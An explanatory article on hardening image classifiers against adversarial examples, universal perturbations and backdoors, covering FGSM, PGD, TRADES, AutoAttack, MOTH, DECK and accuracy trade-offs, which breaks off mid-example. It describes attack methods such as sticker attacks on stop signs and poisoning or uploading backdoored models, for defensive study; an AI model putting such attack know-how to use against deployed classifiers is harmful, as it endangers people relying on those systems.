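# Hardening neural networks with generated attacks: adversarial training, universal adversarial training and backdoor hardening

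## What does it mean to harden a model with generated attacks?

Hardening a machine-learning model means training it further, or training it differently, so that it is harder to cause wrong answers by changing its input. One large group of methods does this with generated attacks, in which a program searches for input changes that make the model give a wrong answer. The model then trains on the changed inputs, labeled with the correct answers.

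The work began with image classifiers, and most of the evidence still comes from them. In 2013 two research groups independently found an effective way to compute small changes to an input that make a classifier fail, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). Both groups used the model's gradients, as do most of the defences.

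### A classifier, its loss and its gradient

An image classifier is a function that takes in a picture and outputs a probability for each class. The class with the highest probability becomes the label. The picture is represented as a list of numbers, commonly between 0 and 255, and a colour image 224 pixels on each side has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 of them. The probabilities depend on both the picture and the function's weights, which are often millions of adjustable numbers. Training is the process of setting these weights.

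The loss is a score for how wrong a model's answer is, and training uses it to adjust the model's weights. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. If a picture shows a stop sign and the model gives "stop" a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.11. At a probability of 0.1, it is about 2.30. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one per weight, that give how fast the loss changes as each weight increases slightly. Training moves every weight a small step against its slope and repeats this with one batch of labelled pictures after another.

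An attacker can compute the same kind of gradient for the pixels instead of the weights. It gives the slope of the loss for each pixel value, and a step along these slopes increases the loss. Each value needs to change only slightly, because the effects of all 150,528 changes add up.

### One stop sign, altered in several ways

An attacker can change a photograph of a stop sign so that a classifier that labeled it correctly now labels it "speed limit". The changed photograph is an adversarial example. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, defines an adversarial example as a point x′ = x + δ, where x is the original picture, the change δ is no larger than a limit ε, and the classifier's label for x′ is wrong. The limit ε is called the perturbation budget. A budget of 8/255 lets each pixel value move by at most 8 steps on the scale from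 0 to 255, which a person will hardly notice. The attacker computes a separate δ for each photograph, even when two photographs show the same sign.

A cruder version alters the sign itself. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), researchers put black and white stickers on a real stop sign and made an academic classifier give the wrong label they had chosen in 100% of laboratory images and 84.8% of video frames from a moving vehicle. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) reports that attacks succeeded every time against certain functions of certain commercial products, but were much less successful overall than the academic results had suggested. One likely reason is that commercial systems commonly keep a record of signs they have already located, so a few misread frames matter less.

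A universal perturbation is one fixed change that misleads the model when added to most inputs. The pattern that spoils the stop sign also spoils a yield sign or a photograph of a dog. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) showed that such patterns exist for leading classifiers, are close to invisible, and carry over well from one network to another. An attacker can therefore compute the pattern once, in advance. But the change has to be larger than one made for a single image. Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018) point out in *Universal Adversarial Training* that early universal perturbations on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, moved pixel values by up to 10 steps, while changes of 2 steps were often enough when each image got its own perturbation.

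A backdoor is a model's tendency to give a particular wrong answer whenever a trigger is present. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) used a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note as the trigger. They added copies of training pictures with the square pasted onto the stop signs, labelled those signs as speed-limit signs, and trained a sign detector on the mixture. Its average accuracy on ordinary pictures was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a detector trained only on the original pictures, so a customer who tested it on ordinary pictures would have found nothing wrong. With the yellow square in place, it labelled 90.3% of stop signs as speed-limit signs. They then photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it note on it, and the detector classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

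### Backdoors that nobody planted, and backdoors without a patch

The yellow square is an injected backdoor, which means an attacker planted it. A natural backdoor is a trigger that works on a normally trained model although nobody planted it. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) searched for natural backdoors in models from public repositories. For one ImageNet classifier, they found a patch of roughly 22 × 22 pixels, about 0.9% of the picture, that sent 93.82% of the 50,000 validation images to a single class. A planted patch they used for comparison covered 4.6% of the picture. They found 315 natural backdoors across 56 downloaded models, with at least one in every model. They attribute these backdoors mainly to the composition of the training data.

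A natural backdoor resembles a universal perturbation, since each is a single change that exploits a model nobody has tampered with. Tao and colleagues distinguish them by aim and visibility. A universal perturbation, in its original form, targets no particular wrong label and must be nearly invisible. A natural backdoor's trigger leads to a chosen label and may be plainly visible, as long as a person would still label the image correctly.

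The yellow square is also a patch backdoor: its trigger is a fixed pattern in a small part of the image. Written out, with p for the pattern,

$$x' = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot p .$$

Here m is a mask the same size as the picture, with a value between 0 and 1 at each pixel, and ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. Where m is 0, the original pixel stays, and where m is 1, the pattern replaces it.

A pervasive backdoor has a trigger that alters nearly the whole image. The *DECK* paper (Tao, Liu and colleagues, 2022), which presents a method for hardening models against these backdoors, lists several kinds. An Instagram filter might turn the stop sign greyish, or the image might have a random pattern or faint stripes blended over it. A slight warp might bend the sign's straight edges, or a generative network might repaint the scene in sunrise colours. A filter or warp applies the same rule to every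 picture, but the pixel changes differ between pictures.

### Who the attacker is

Adversarial examples, universal perturbations and natural backdoors only require the attacker to alter inputs to a finished model. For example, someone with access to a road could place a sticker there. Finding the right change is easiest with a copy of the model, but attackers can also find it by submitting images and seeing the model's answers. According to Vassilev and colleagues, this typically takes fewer than 1,000 queries.

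To use an injected backdoor, an attacker must influence the model's training and later put the trigger on an input. The attacker can poison the data by adding mislabelled pictures with the trigger to a training set that somebody else will use. The attacker can also supply the model itself. Gu and colleagues describe a hired trainer who returns tampered weights, and a stranger who uploads a tampered model for others to download and adapt. They tested the second case by taking a backdoored model trained on US traffic signs and retraining its last layers on Swedish signs. The new model classified 74.9% of clean pictures correctly, but only 61.6% of those with the trigger, so part of the backdoor survived.

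Zhao warns that training against small changes to each picture may harden a classifier against those changes without detecting a backdoor introduced through the training set.

### The common template

Most hardening methods are versions of one optimisation problem. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put it at the centre of the field, borrowing a form with a long history in robust optimisation. In general terms it reads

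$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{a\in\mathcal{A}}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(f_{\theta}(a(x_i)),\,y_i\big).$$

θ is the weights, and f_θ is the classifier with those weights. x_i is the i-th of N training pictures, y_i is its correct label, and L is the loss. An attack a is a rule that turns each picture into an altered one, and 𝒜 is the family of attacks the designer allows. The inner "max" finds the attack in 𝒜 that raises the average loss most, and the outer "min" finds the weights that make this highest average loss as small as possible.

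In practice the two steps alternate. The program holds the weights fixed while it searches for a strong attack, usually using gradients. It then keeps that attack fixed and updates the weights so that the model labels the altered pictures correctly. Then it searches again, since the old attack may no longer work on the new weights.

If the loss at the true inner maximum is low enough on every picture, no attack in the family 𝒜 can succeed. This guarantee covers only 𝒜, so training a model against tiny pixel changes doesn't guarantee that it will resist yellow squares. The search for the maximum is also imperfect. It finds a strong attack, but it is rarely possible to prove that no attack in 𝒜 is stronger.

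Backdoor methods change the template slightly. *Model Orthogonalization* (Tao, Liu and colleagues, 2022) introduced MOTH, whose inner step looks for the smallest patch that makes the model classify pictures of one class as another. It does this by lowering the loss for the wrong label while penalising the size of the mask, instead of seeking the highest possible loss on the correct label. The outer step is the same as before. It stamps the patch on training pictures, keeps their correct labels, and updates the weights.

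### Where the methods differ

The methods differ largely in how many inputs share a change, what limits its size, and which model training starts from.

| Method | One change for | Limit on its size | Usual starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | each input | largest change to any pixel value | untrained model |
| Universal adversarial training | all inputs together | largest change to any pixel value | untrained model |
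| MOTH | each ordered pair of classes | size of the patch mask | finished model |
| DECK | each ordered pair of classes (one rule, whose pixel changes vary by image) | distance between internal features | finished model |

An attacker who must use the same change on every picture is weaker than one who can choose a separate change for each. Suppose there are two pictures and two permitted changes. The first change produces a loss of 2 on picture A and 0 on picture B, and the second does the reverse. An attacker who can treat each picture separately gets an average loss of 2, while one who must use the same change on both gets 1. As Shafahi and colleagues note, a model that withstands separate changes within some budget therefore also withstands universal ones within the same budget. But universal attacks tend to use bigger budgets, and in 2018 the researchers could not train models on ImageNet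 against separate changes that large.

Class pairs fall in between, and their number grows quickly with the number of classes. Ten classes make 90 ordered pairs and a thousand make 999,000, so both MOTH and DECK need a way to choose which pairs to spend time on.

The size limit determines which attacks the model trains on. A yellow square changes some pixel values by far more than 8 steps, so it falls outside a budget of 8/255, even though it covers very little of the picture. A colour filter changes nearly every pixel, so a limit on the number of changed pixels is useless for it. For DECK, Tao and colleagues therefore pass the picture before and after the change through a separate, already trained network and compare its internal features, which are numbers that reflect properties such as colour and texture. MOTH and DECK also use the size of the smallest trigger that works between two classes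 to measure how far apart they are, which is called class distance.

Training from scratch lets the attacks shape the model from the first step, but it requires the full training data and a full training run. MOTH and DECK can instead start from a model that somebody else has trained, whether clean, poisoned or already adversarially trained. DECK assumes that only 5% of the original training data is available, and MOTH assumes the same when it is used to remove an injected backdoor. Tao and colleagues state that a model hardened with MOTH does not defend against adversarial examples.

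### Three numbers for judging a model

Suppose somebody tests a sign classifier on 1,000 photographs. It labels 950 of the unaltered photographs correctly, so its clean accuracy is 95%. The tester then attacks each photograph separately within a budget of 8/255, and the classifier still labels 480 correctly, so its robust accuracy at that budget is 48%. Robust accuracy is only meaningful when reported with the budget, because a larger budget would lower it.

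Finally, the tester puts a yellow square on the 100 stop signs. The classifier labels 90 of them "speed limit", 6 "stop" and 4 "yield". The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that receive the attacker's chosen label, here 90%. The 4 signs labeled "yield" are errors, but they don't count as attack successes. If the trigger is meant to work on every class, the tester puts it on pictures of all classes except the target, where the attacker's label would be correct anyway.

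Clean accuracy is a simple count, but the other two numbers depend on the attack that produced them. A weak attack makes the model look more robust than it is, so the 48% is an upper bound. A better search might have broken some of the 480 survivors. Vassilev and colleagues describe a history of published defences that did well against weak attacks and then failed against stronger ones. They recommend testing with adaptive attacks, which the tester designs with knowledge of the defence. One group of researchers used adaptive attacks against 13 published defences and got past all of them.

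## How does standard adversarial training work, and how much accuracy does it cost?

Standard adversarial training gives each training picture its own perturbation and computes a new one every time the picture comes up, so the attack has to be fast. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which needs only one gradient per picture. Before that, researchers had used a slow optimisation for every picture, which made training on the results impractical.

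### One step along the gradient

FGSM computes the slope of the loss for every pixel value and then moves each value by the whole budget ε in the direction that raises the loss:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x), y)\big).$$

The sign function keeps only whether each pixel's slope is positive or negative, so a pixel with a slope of 0.002 moves as far as one with a slope of 5. If the loss were a linear function of the pixels, this would be the strongest possible attack, because the budget limits each pixel separately and the attack moves every pixel by the full amount allowed.

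Goodfellow and colleagues suspected that neural networks are close enough to linear for this to work. They started with a model that multiplies each of n inputs by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights have an average size of m and the attack can change each input by up to ε, it can move the sum by εmn. With 150,528 inputs, an average weight size of 0.01 and an ε of 8/255, the sum moves by about 47, although no input moves by more than 0.032.

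They tested the attack on MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Pixel values range from 0 to 1, and the attack had a budget of 0.25. People can still read the altered digits, but one of their networks got 89.4% of them wrong. They then trained the same kind of network on the average of two losses, one for the clean image and one for its FGSM version, and the error on attacked digits fell to 17.9%. In an earlier run with a smaller network, the error on clean digits also fell, from 0.94% to 0.84%.

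The gradient was essential. A network trained with random changes instead, with 0.25 added to or subtracted from each pixel at random, still misclassified 86.2% of the FGSM images. The effects of random changes to many pixels mostly cancel out, so these changes rarely give the network difficult examples to learn from.

### Several smaller steps

The slopes that FGSM uses are only exact at the original picture. On a curved loss they may be wrong by the time the pixels have moved by ε. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes shorter steps and recomputes the slopes after each one:

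$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x^{t}), y)\big)\Big).$$

Here α is the step length, and Π is the projection, which moves any pixel value outside the budget back to the nearest allowed value. Despite the name "gradient descent", the attack increases the loss. For CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps, a budget of 8 and a step length of 2, on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. For example, if a pixel has the value 100, the attack might start it at a random 105. While the slope of the loss for that pixel stays positive, the value rises to 107 and then to 109, which the projection cuts back to 108, where it remains. If the slope turns negative, the value starts to fall, a change of direction that FGSM cannot make because it takes only one step.

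A search like PGD can get stuck on a minor peak of the loss. To test how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures. The searches ended at many different peaks, but these had nearly the same height, with no outliers. The researchers conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would find much higher peaks, so a network trained to withstand PGD would also withstand other gradient attacks.

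### The training loop and its price in computing time

Their training loop adds a random perturbation within the budget to each picture in a batch, then refines it with seven PGD steps. It then updates the weights once on the attacked pictures.

This update follows the weight gradient at the worst perturbation, which changes whenever the weights do. Danskin's theorem, a result from optimisation theory, shows that the update still lowers the worst-case loss if the search finds the true maximum and the functions are smooth. Neural networks meet neither condition exactly, but the loss on attacked pictures still fell steadily during training.

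Adversarial training takes longer than ordinary training because generating the attacks requires extra gradient passes, each of which runs a batch forward through the network and then backward. Ordinary training needs one pass per weight update, and training on FGSM images needs two. Training with K-step PGD needs K + 1, so the seven-step version needs eight, and a ten-hour training run would take roughly eighty hours.

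Attempts to reduce the computation have had problems. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on FGSM pictures with a large perturbation budget learned to handle only that narrow set of pictures and had no resistance to PGD. In *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, Wang, Ding and Wang (2026) started from a trained network and updated only about 5% of its weights. Peak memory fell from 6.55 to 5.58 gibibytes, but the time per step hardly changed (1.114 seconds against 1.118) because the method still computes all the gradients.

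Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on clean images. On CIFAR-10, the wide network that Mądry and colleagues used reached 95.2% with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training. In return, the adversarially trained network labelled 56.1% of images correctly under FGSM, 50.0% under seven-step PGD and 45.8% under twenty-step PGD.

### Choosing how much accuracy to give up

The loop above trains only on attacked pictures and has no setting for how much clean accuracy should count. TRADES, a method from Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, adds one. It starts from the fact that an attacker succeeds on two groups of pictures: those the model already gets wrong, and those it gets right but that lie within ε of a decision boundary, where the label changes. TRADES gives each group its own term in the loss:

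$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[L\big(f_\theta(x),y\big) + \beta \max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x), f_\theta(x')\big)\Big].$$

The first term rewards correct labels on clean pictures. The second, weighted by β, penalises any difference between the model's outputs on a clean picture and its attacked version, whatever the label. On CIFAR-10 with a mid-sized network, a β of 0.1 gave 91.31% clean and 26.53% robust accuracy. Raising β to 1 gave 87.01% and 44.68%, and raising it to 5 gave 81.72% and 50.64%. The first increase raised robust accuracy by 18 points and lowered clean accuracy by about 4, while the second raised robust accuracy by only 6 points and lowered clean accuracy by about 5.

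### Why PGD is no longer enough for scoring

The robust accuracies so far were measured against PGD or FGSM, but a network can do well against PGD without being robust. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, attributed this to PGD's fixed step size, the cross-entropy loss, and testing with only one type of attack.

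The trouble with the loss comes from how a classifier converts its raw score for each class, called a logit, into a probability. Multiplying all the logits by 1,000 leaves every label the same but pushes the top probability so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero, and PGD then has no gradient to follow. Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 defence in which the gradient was zero for almost every pixel. PGD worked far better against it once they divided its logits by a constant, even though the classifier was otherwise the same.

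They proposed a different loss for the attack, the difference of logits ratio:

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y) = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}.$$

Here z_y is the logit of the correct class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. Multiplying all the logits by 1,000 scales the top and bottom of the fraction equally, so the ratio stays the same. They also replaced the fixed step length with a rule that starts with long steps, halves them when progress stalls, and resumes from the best point found so far. Over 43 defended models, the new step rule alone lowered average robust accuracy from 54.84% to 54.00%, and adding the new loss lowered it to 48.53%.

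AutoAttack combines four attacks and counts a picture as robust only if all four fail. Two are versions of the improved PGD, one with each loss. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change that alters the label. The fourth, Square Attack, tries up to 5,000 altered pictures without using gradients, which helps against models whose gradients are misleading. AutoAttack doesn't need to be tuned for each model, so different laboratories can get comparable results.

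Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. Robust accuracy was lower than the papers had reported in all but two cases, and more than 10 points lower for 13 models. The gap is usually smaller for plain adversarial training. For example, the fully trained network in the sparse fine-tuning experiments scored 43.60% under twenty-step PGD and 41.16% under AutoAttack. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test, though an adaptive attack may lower accuracy further.

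### What 186 robust models lost

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks robust models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. It doesn't list the accuracy ordinary training would have achieved, and papers on robust models seldom do either. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 models on the leaderboard with ordinarily trained ("vanilla") ones.

The models fall into four tracks, each with its own pictures and its own limit on how much an attacker can change them. Three tracks limit the change to each pixel value. The fourth limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes to 0.5, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. Under that limit, an attacker could change one pixel value by 0.5, or all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture by about 0.009 each.

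Bunzel used five reference points, because "an ordinary model" could mean many things. Three come from Papers with Code, a website that collects benchmark results: the best ordinary model, the median one, and the median of the top ten. The fourth is the best ordinary model that existed by the year the robust model appeared. The fifth is an ordinary model with the same architecture as the robust one, meaning the same arrangement and size of layers. The table gives mean accuracies in per cent and mean losses of clean accuracy in percentage points.

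| Track and budget | Robust models | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Loss against best | Against top-ten median | Against median | Against best by that year | Against matched architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per value | 98 | 87.49 | 53.44 | 12.01 | 11.79 | 11.41 | 11.92 | 7.59 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 in total | 20 | 91.79 | 76.36 | 7.71 | 7.50 | 7.11 | 7.70 | 3.50 |
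| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per value | 38 | 66.61 | 32.12 | 29.47 | 27.19 | 24.34 | 29.40 | 17.47 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per value | 30 | 73.12 | 46.69 | 17.88 | 16.73 | 9.48 | 17.76 | 8.52 |

The average accuracy loss ranges from 7.7 to 29.5 points against the best ordinary model, and from 3.5 to 17.5 points against a matched architecture. The loss is largest by every measure on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes and images the same size as CIFAR-10's. Excluding ordinary models trained on extra data changes the averages by about a point at most. Matching by year also makes almost no difference, because the best ordinary models came early. For example, the CIFAR-10 record of 99.5% dates from 2020.

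The matched architecture is the fairest of these references for judging adversarial training itself, because a comparison with the best ordinary model also counts any difference between the two network designs. But the matching is rough. For 94 of the 184 matched models, Bunzel uses a related architecture because the same one has no published ordinary accuracy. For example, a robust network 70 layers deep is compared with an ordinary one 40 layers deep and half as wide. With exact matches only, the range narrows to 4.0–14.0 points, though the CIFAR-100 figure then rests on just ten models. The comparison may also understate the loss in accuracy, since about a quarter of the robust models in the largest track had extra training data.

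The most robust model on the list for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 has 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy, up from 87.3% and 45.8% for the 2017 model, which was tested against a weaker attack. The newer model still mislabels 6.4% of clean pictures, compared with 0.5% for the best ordinary model. On ImageNet, the most robust model reaches 78.80% clean and 62.12% robust accuracy, with perturbations limited to 4/255. The list ends in 2024.

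### An argument that the loss is unavoidable

The accuracy loss is so persistent that better training might not be able to remove it. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed a simple classification problem in which the trade-off between robustness and accuracy is unavoidable.

Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. It has one strong feature, which equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. It also has many weak features, say 10,000, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0.03y and variance 1, so a single weak feature predicts y only slightly better than chance.

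The average of the weak features still has a mean of 0.03y, but its standard deviation is only 1/√10,000 = 0.01, so the mean lies three standard deviations on the correct side of zero. A classifier that outputs the sign of this average is right about 99.9% of the time, compared with 95% for the strong feature. Ordinary training therefore favors using the weak features.

An attacker who can shift each feature by up to 0.06 moves every weak feature against the label. The mean of their average becomes −0.03y, and the classifier is right only about 0.1% of the time. The strong feature is +1 or −1, so a shift of 0.06 cannot change its sign. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

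Combining the features differently doesn't avoid the problem. After the shift, the weak features of a +1 example have the same distribution as those of a clean −1 example, so only the strong feature can distinguish the two. It equals +1 in 95% of the attacked +1 examples and in 5% of the clean −1 examples, so any given input is at most 19 times as likely to occur in the first group as in the second. If a classifier wrongly labels a share δ of the clean −1 examples as +1, it can correctly label at most a share 19δ of the attacked +1 examples. With a clean accuracy of 99%, robust accuracy therefore cannot exceed 19%. At 96% the limit is 76%, and at 95% the two accuracies can be equal.

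The bound holds for every classifier and any amount of training data. Tsipras and colleagues also proved that, on data of this kind, a standard linear classifier relies on the weak features after ordinary training and on the strong one after adversarial training, which is a reason to train on attacks.

### Limited data, limited models and attempts to shrink the loss

The argument depends on the strong feature being wrong 5% of the time. If photographs contain features that reliably identify the object and survive small pixel changes, an accurate and robust classifier exists, and the lost accuracy comes from training that fails to find it. People seem to recognise objects from such features. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people score below the best models on some benchmarks, possibly because the models also use fragile features that people ignore.

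One possible reason for the failure is that the model is too small. A boundary that stays some distance from every training picture is more complicated than one that only separates the classes. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, the networks gave every picture the same label, although ordinary training of the same networks worked. Larger networks reached a lower loss on attacked pictures.

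Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, took this idea to its limit by letting a two-class classifier have any boundary. They compared the boundary that is best under attack with the one that makes the fewest errors on clean inputs. As the budget ε shrinks, the distance between the two is at most proportional to ε if the clean boundary is smooth, and to √ε if it has corners. This supports the view that inflexible models cause part of the loss, but it does not predict how much accuracy is lost on CIFAR-10. The result bounds the distance between boundaries, and the number of mislabelled pictures depends on how many lie between them. The constants in the bound can also grow with the number of features. The proof for finite data requires a number of examples that grows exponentially with the number of features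 and would have thousands of digits for even a tiny photograph.

The amount of data may be a tighter limit on robustness. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) studied simplified versions of transformers, the type of network behind language models. The simplified networks receive a few labelled examples along with each question. Ordinary prediction needed one example to come close to the best achievable error, while robust prediction needed a number proportional to the square root of the number of features to come equally close.

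But Kumano also proved that in this setting the trade-off remains even with unlimited data, because the best classifier for clean inputs differs from the best one under attack. When the features are uncorrelated, the best classifier for clean inputs gives feature i a weight proportional to μᵢ/λᵢ, where μᵢ is the feature's mean and λᵢ its variance. The best classifier under attack uses μᵢ/(λᵢ + τ) instead, where τ grows with the attacker's budget. Suppose a faint but steady feature has mean 0.1 and variance 0.01, and a strong but noisy one has mean 1 and variance 1. Without an attack, their weights are 10 and 1. With τ = 1, they become about 0.1 and 0.5, so the strong feature now has the larger weight.

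Adversarial training had the same effects, to varying degrees, in experiments with more realistic transformers and real photographs. On two-class tasks from the Caltech-256 photo collection, it raised robust accuracy from 23.8% to 62.4% and lowered clean accuracy only from 78.0% to 74.6%. On tasks from Tiny ImageNet, another photo collection, clean accuracy fell by about 10 points.

In experiments by Tsipras and colleagues, adversarial training improved clean accuracy when there were few training images, most clearly on MNIST, because the attacked images acted as extra data. As the training set grew, the ordinary model overtook the adversarially trained one, which is the opposite of what we would expect if lack of data fully explained the accuracy gap. Together with Kumano's proof, this makes it likely that some loss would remain at any realistic amount of data, though neither result shows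 how large that loss must be for photographs.

Some of the current accuracy loss looks avoidable. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) used weaker perturbations on only the CIFAR-10 training images that an attack could already break with a tenth of the usual budget. This improved clean accuracy and left robust accuracy almost unchanged, whereas weakening the perturbations on the other images badly reduced robustness. Their explanation is that full perturbations near a decision boundary complicate the boundary without teaching the network anything that carries over to new images. Another approach, from Bunzel's list, combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one and comes within 4.27 points of the best ordinary model on CIFAR-10, the smallest gap in its track.

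Other ways of making adversarial training more efficient only shift the balance between clean and robust accuracy. In the sparse fine-tuning experiments of Wang and colleagues, an image transformer had 96.26% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 before adversarial training and 85.04% after full adversarial training. Updating only a selected subset of the weights gave slightly higher robust accuracy under AutoAttack (41.61% against 41.16%), but clean accuracy fell further, to 82.55%. Wang and colleagues state that the trade-off remains.

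### Resistance to one kind of change and exposure to another

Adversarial training gives up this accuracy to protect against the kind of change used in training, and the protection can end abruptly. The MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained with a budget of 0.3 held up well against attacks within that budget, but its accuracy dropped sharply once attacks went slightly beyond it.

Wang and colleagues also tested their networks on CIFAR-10-C, a version of the CIFAR-10 test set with image corruptions such as noise, blur and fog. At the highest severity, the ordinary network labelled 77.01% of the images correctly, and the fully adversarially trained one 69.58%. The adversarially trained network lost less accuracy relative to its performance on clean images, about 15 points against 19, but it started lower and still finished behind. Anyone worried mainly about bad weather or a poor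 camera would therefore have done better with ordinary training. Corruption also reduced the adversarially trained network's accuracy under attack. Under twenty-step PGD at the usual budget of 8/255, it was 43.60% on clean test images and 25.21% on corrupted ones.

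## How does universal adversarial training work, and what does it protect against?

Universal adversarial training adds the same perturbation to every picture in a batch, strengthens it slightly, and carries it over to the next batch. This takes much less computation than training with PGD, the multi-step attack that builds a new perturbation for each picture. The resulting models resist universal perturbations well but have little protection against perturbations made for a single picture.

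### Finding one perturbation for many images

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues searched for a universal perturbation that stays within a budget and changes the labels of at least a chosen share of images, say 80%. Their search starts with a blank perturbation v and goes through a set of images one at a time. If v already changes an image's label, the search moves on. Otherwise, a routine called DeepFool looks for the smallest extra change that pushes the image, with v already added, across a decision boundary. The search then adds this change to v and cuts v back to the budget. It makes several passes through the set until v changes enough labels.

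The search used 10,000 ImageNet pictures and could change each pixel value by at most 10 on the 0–255 scale. The resulting perturbations changed the labels that the networks assigned to 77.8% to 93.7% of 50,000 new pictures, depending on the network. For one network, 500 pictures, fewer than one for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, were enough to find a perturbation that changed more than 30% of the labels.

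A single pattern works on many pictures because the network's nearest decision boundaries lie in similar directions from them. For each picture, the smallest change that alters the label points toward the nearest boundary. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues collected these directions for many pictures and found that a small number of main directions accounted for most of them. A random perturbation fooled one network on about 10% of pictures. A random mixture of the 100 main directions, with the same size, fooled it on nearly 38%, and the universal perturbation fooled it on about 85%.

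The search is slow because DeepFool has to solve a separate optimisation problem for every picture that v doesn't yet fool. Shafahi and colleagues ran ten passes over 5,000 pictures on a network called InceptionV1, which took 9,856 seconds, or about 2.7 hours. Training involves many thousands of weight updates, so repeating the search after each one would take far too long.

The first attempt at hardening therefore used perturbations computed in advance. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues made ten of them for one network, added a randomly chosen one to about half of the training pictures, and trained the network for five more passes through the data. A new universal perturbation computed for the hardened network changed 76.2% of labels, compared with 93.7% before hardening. After a second round, the figure was 80.0%. The network had probably learned to handle little beyond the ten perturbations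 used in training.

### A faster search and a cap on the loss

Shafahi and colleagues replaced the picture-by-picture search with ordinary gradient steps on the average loss of a whole batch:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min\big\{L(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\,y_i),\ \beta\big\}.$$

Here δ is the shared perturbation and β is a cap on the loss of each picture. The cap is necessary because cross-entropy has no upper limit. Suppose there are ten pictures and two possible perturbations. The first makes the network extremely confident in a wrong label for one picture, with a loss of 50, and leaves the other nine correctly labelled, with a loss of 0.1 each. The second fools the network on all ten, with a loss of 3 each. The average loss is 5.09 for the first and 3 for the second, so an uncapped search would select the perturbation that fools the network on only one picture.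 A cap of 9 lowers the first average to 0.99, so the search selects the second perturbation. In tests on an ImageNet network, a cap of 9 produced stronger attacks than no cap.

The new search took 482 seconds on InceptionV1, about a twentieth as long as the old one, and found a stronger perturbation. The network's accuracy on new pictures was 69.7% without an attack, 40.7% with the old search's perturbation and 19.8% with the new search's.

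### Updating the weights and the perturbation together

Shafahi and colleagues then used the same kind of gradient step for training. For each batch, the program adds the current δ to every picture and updates the weights to help the model label the altered pictures correctly. It then computes the slope of the loss with respect to each pixel, averages the slopes over the batch, and moves every entry of δ by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss. It then clips δ to keep it within the budget.

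For example, with a budget of 8, an entry of δ might start at 0 and move to 8. While the average slope stays positive, each further step would take the entry to 16, so the program cuts it back to 8. If the slope turns negative, the entry falls to 0 on one batch and to −8 on the next.

This alternating update needs two gradient passes per batch, one for the weights and one for δ, so it takes about twice as long as ordinary training. Training with seven-step PGD needs eight passes. PGD has to start again with each batch because the images are different, whereas a universal perturbation keeps the improvements from earlier batches and needs only one more step per batch. Models were less robust when δ moved in proportion to the gradient instead of by the full budget.

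Updating the weights and δ at the same time takes almost no more computation than ordinary training. The program computes the slopes for the weights and the pixels in a single backward pass, updates the weights and δ, and uses the new δ on the next batch. The slopes for δ are then one weight update out of date, but Shafahi and colleagues expected this to matter little, because a universal perturbation should work on almost any picture.

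### Why a shared perturbation is a weaker attack

A small linear classifier shows how an attack weakens when it must use the same perturbation for every example. The classifier takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and computes the score 2x₁ − x₂. It answers +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative. The margin of an example is its score multiplied by its correct label, so the answer is correct when the margin is positive. The attacker may change each input by up to 0.5.

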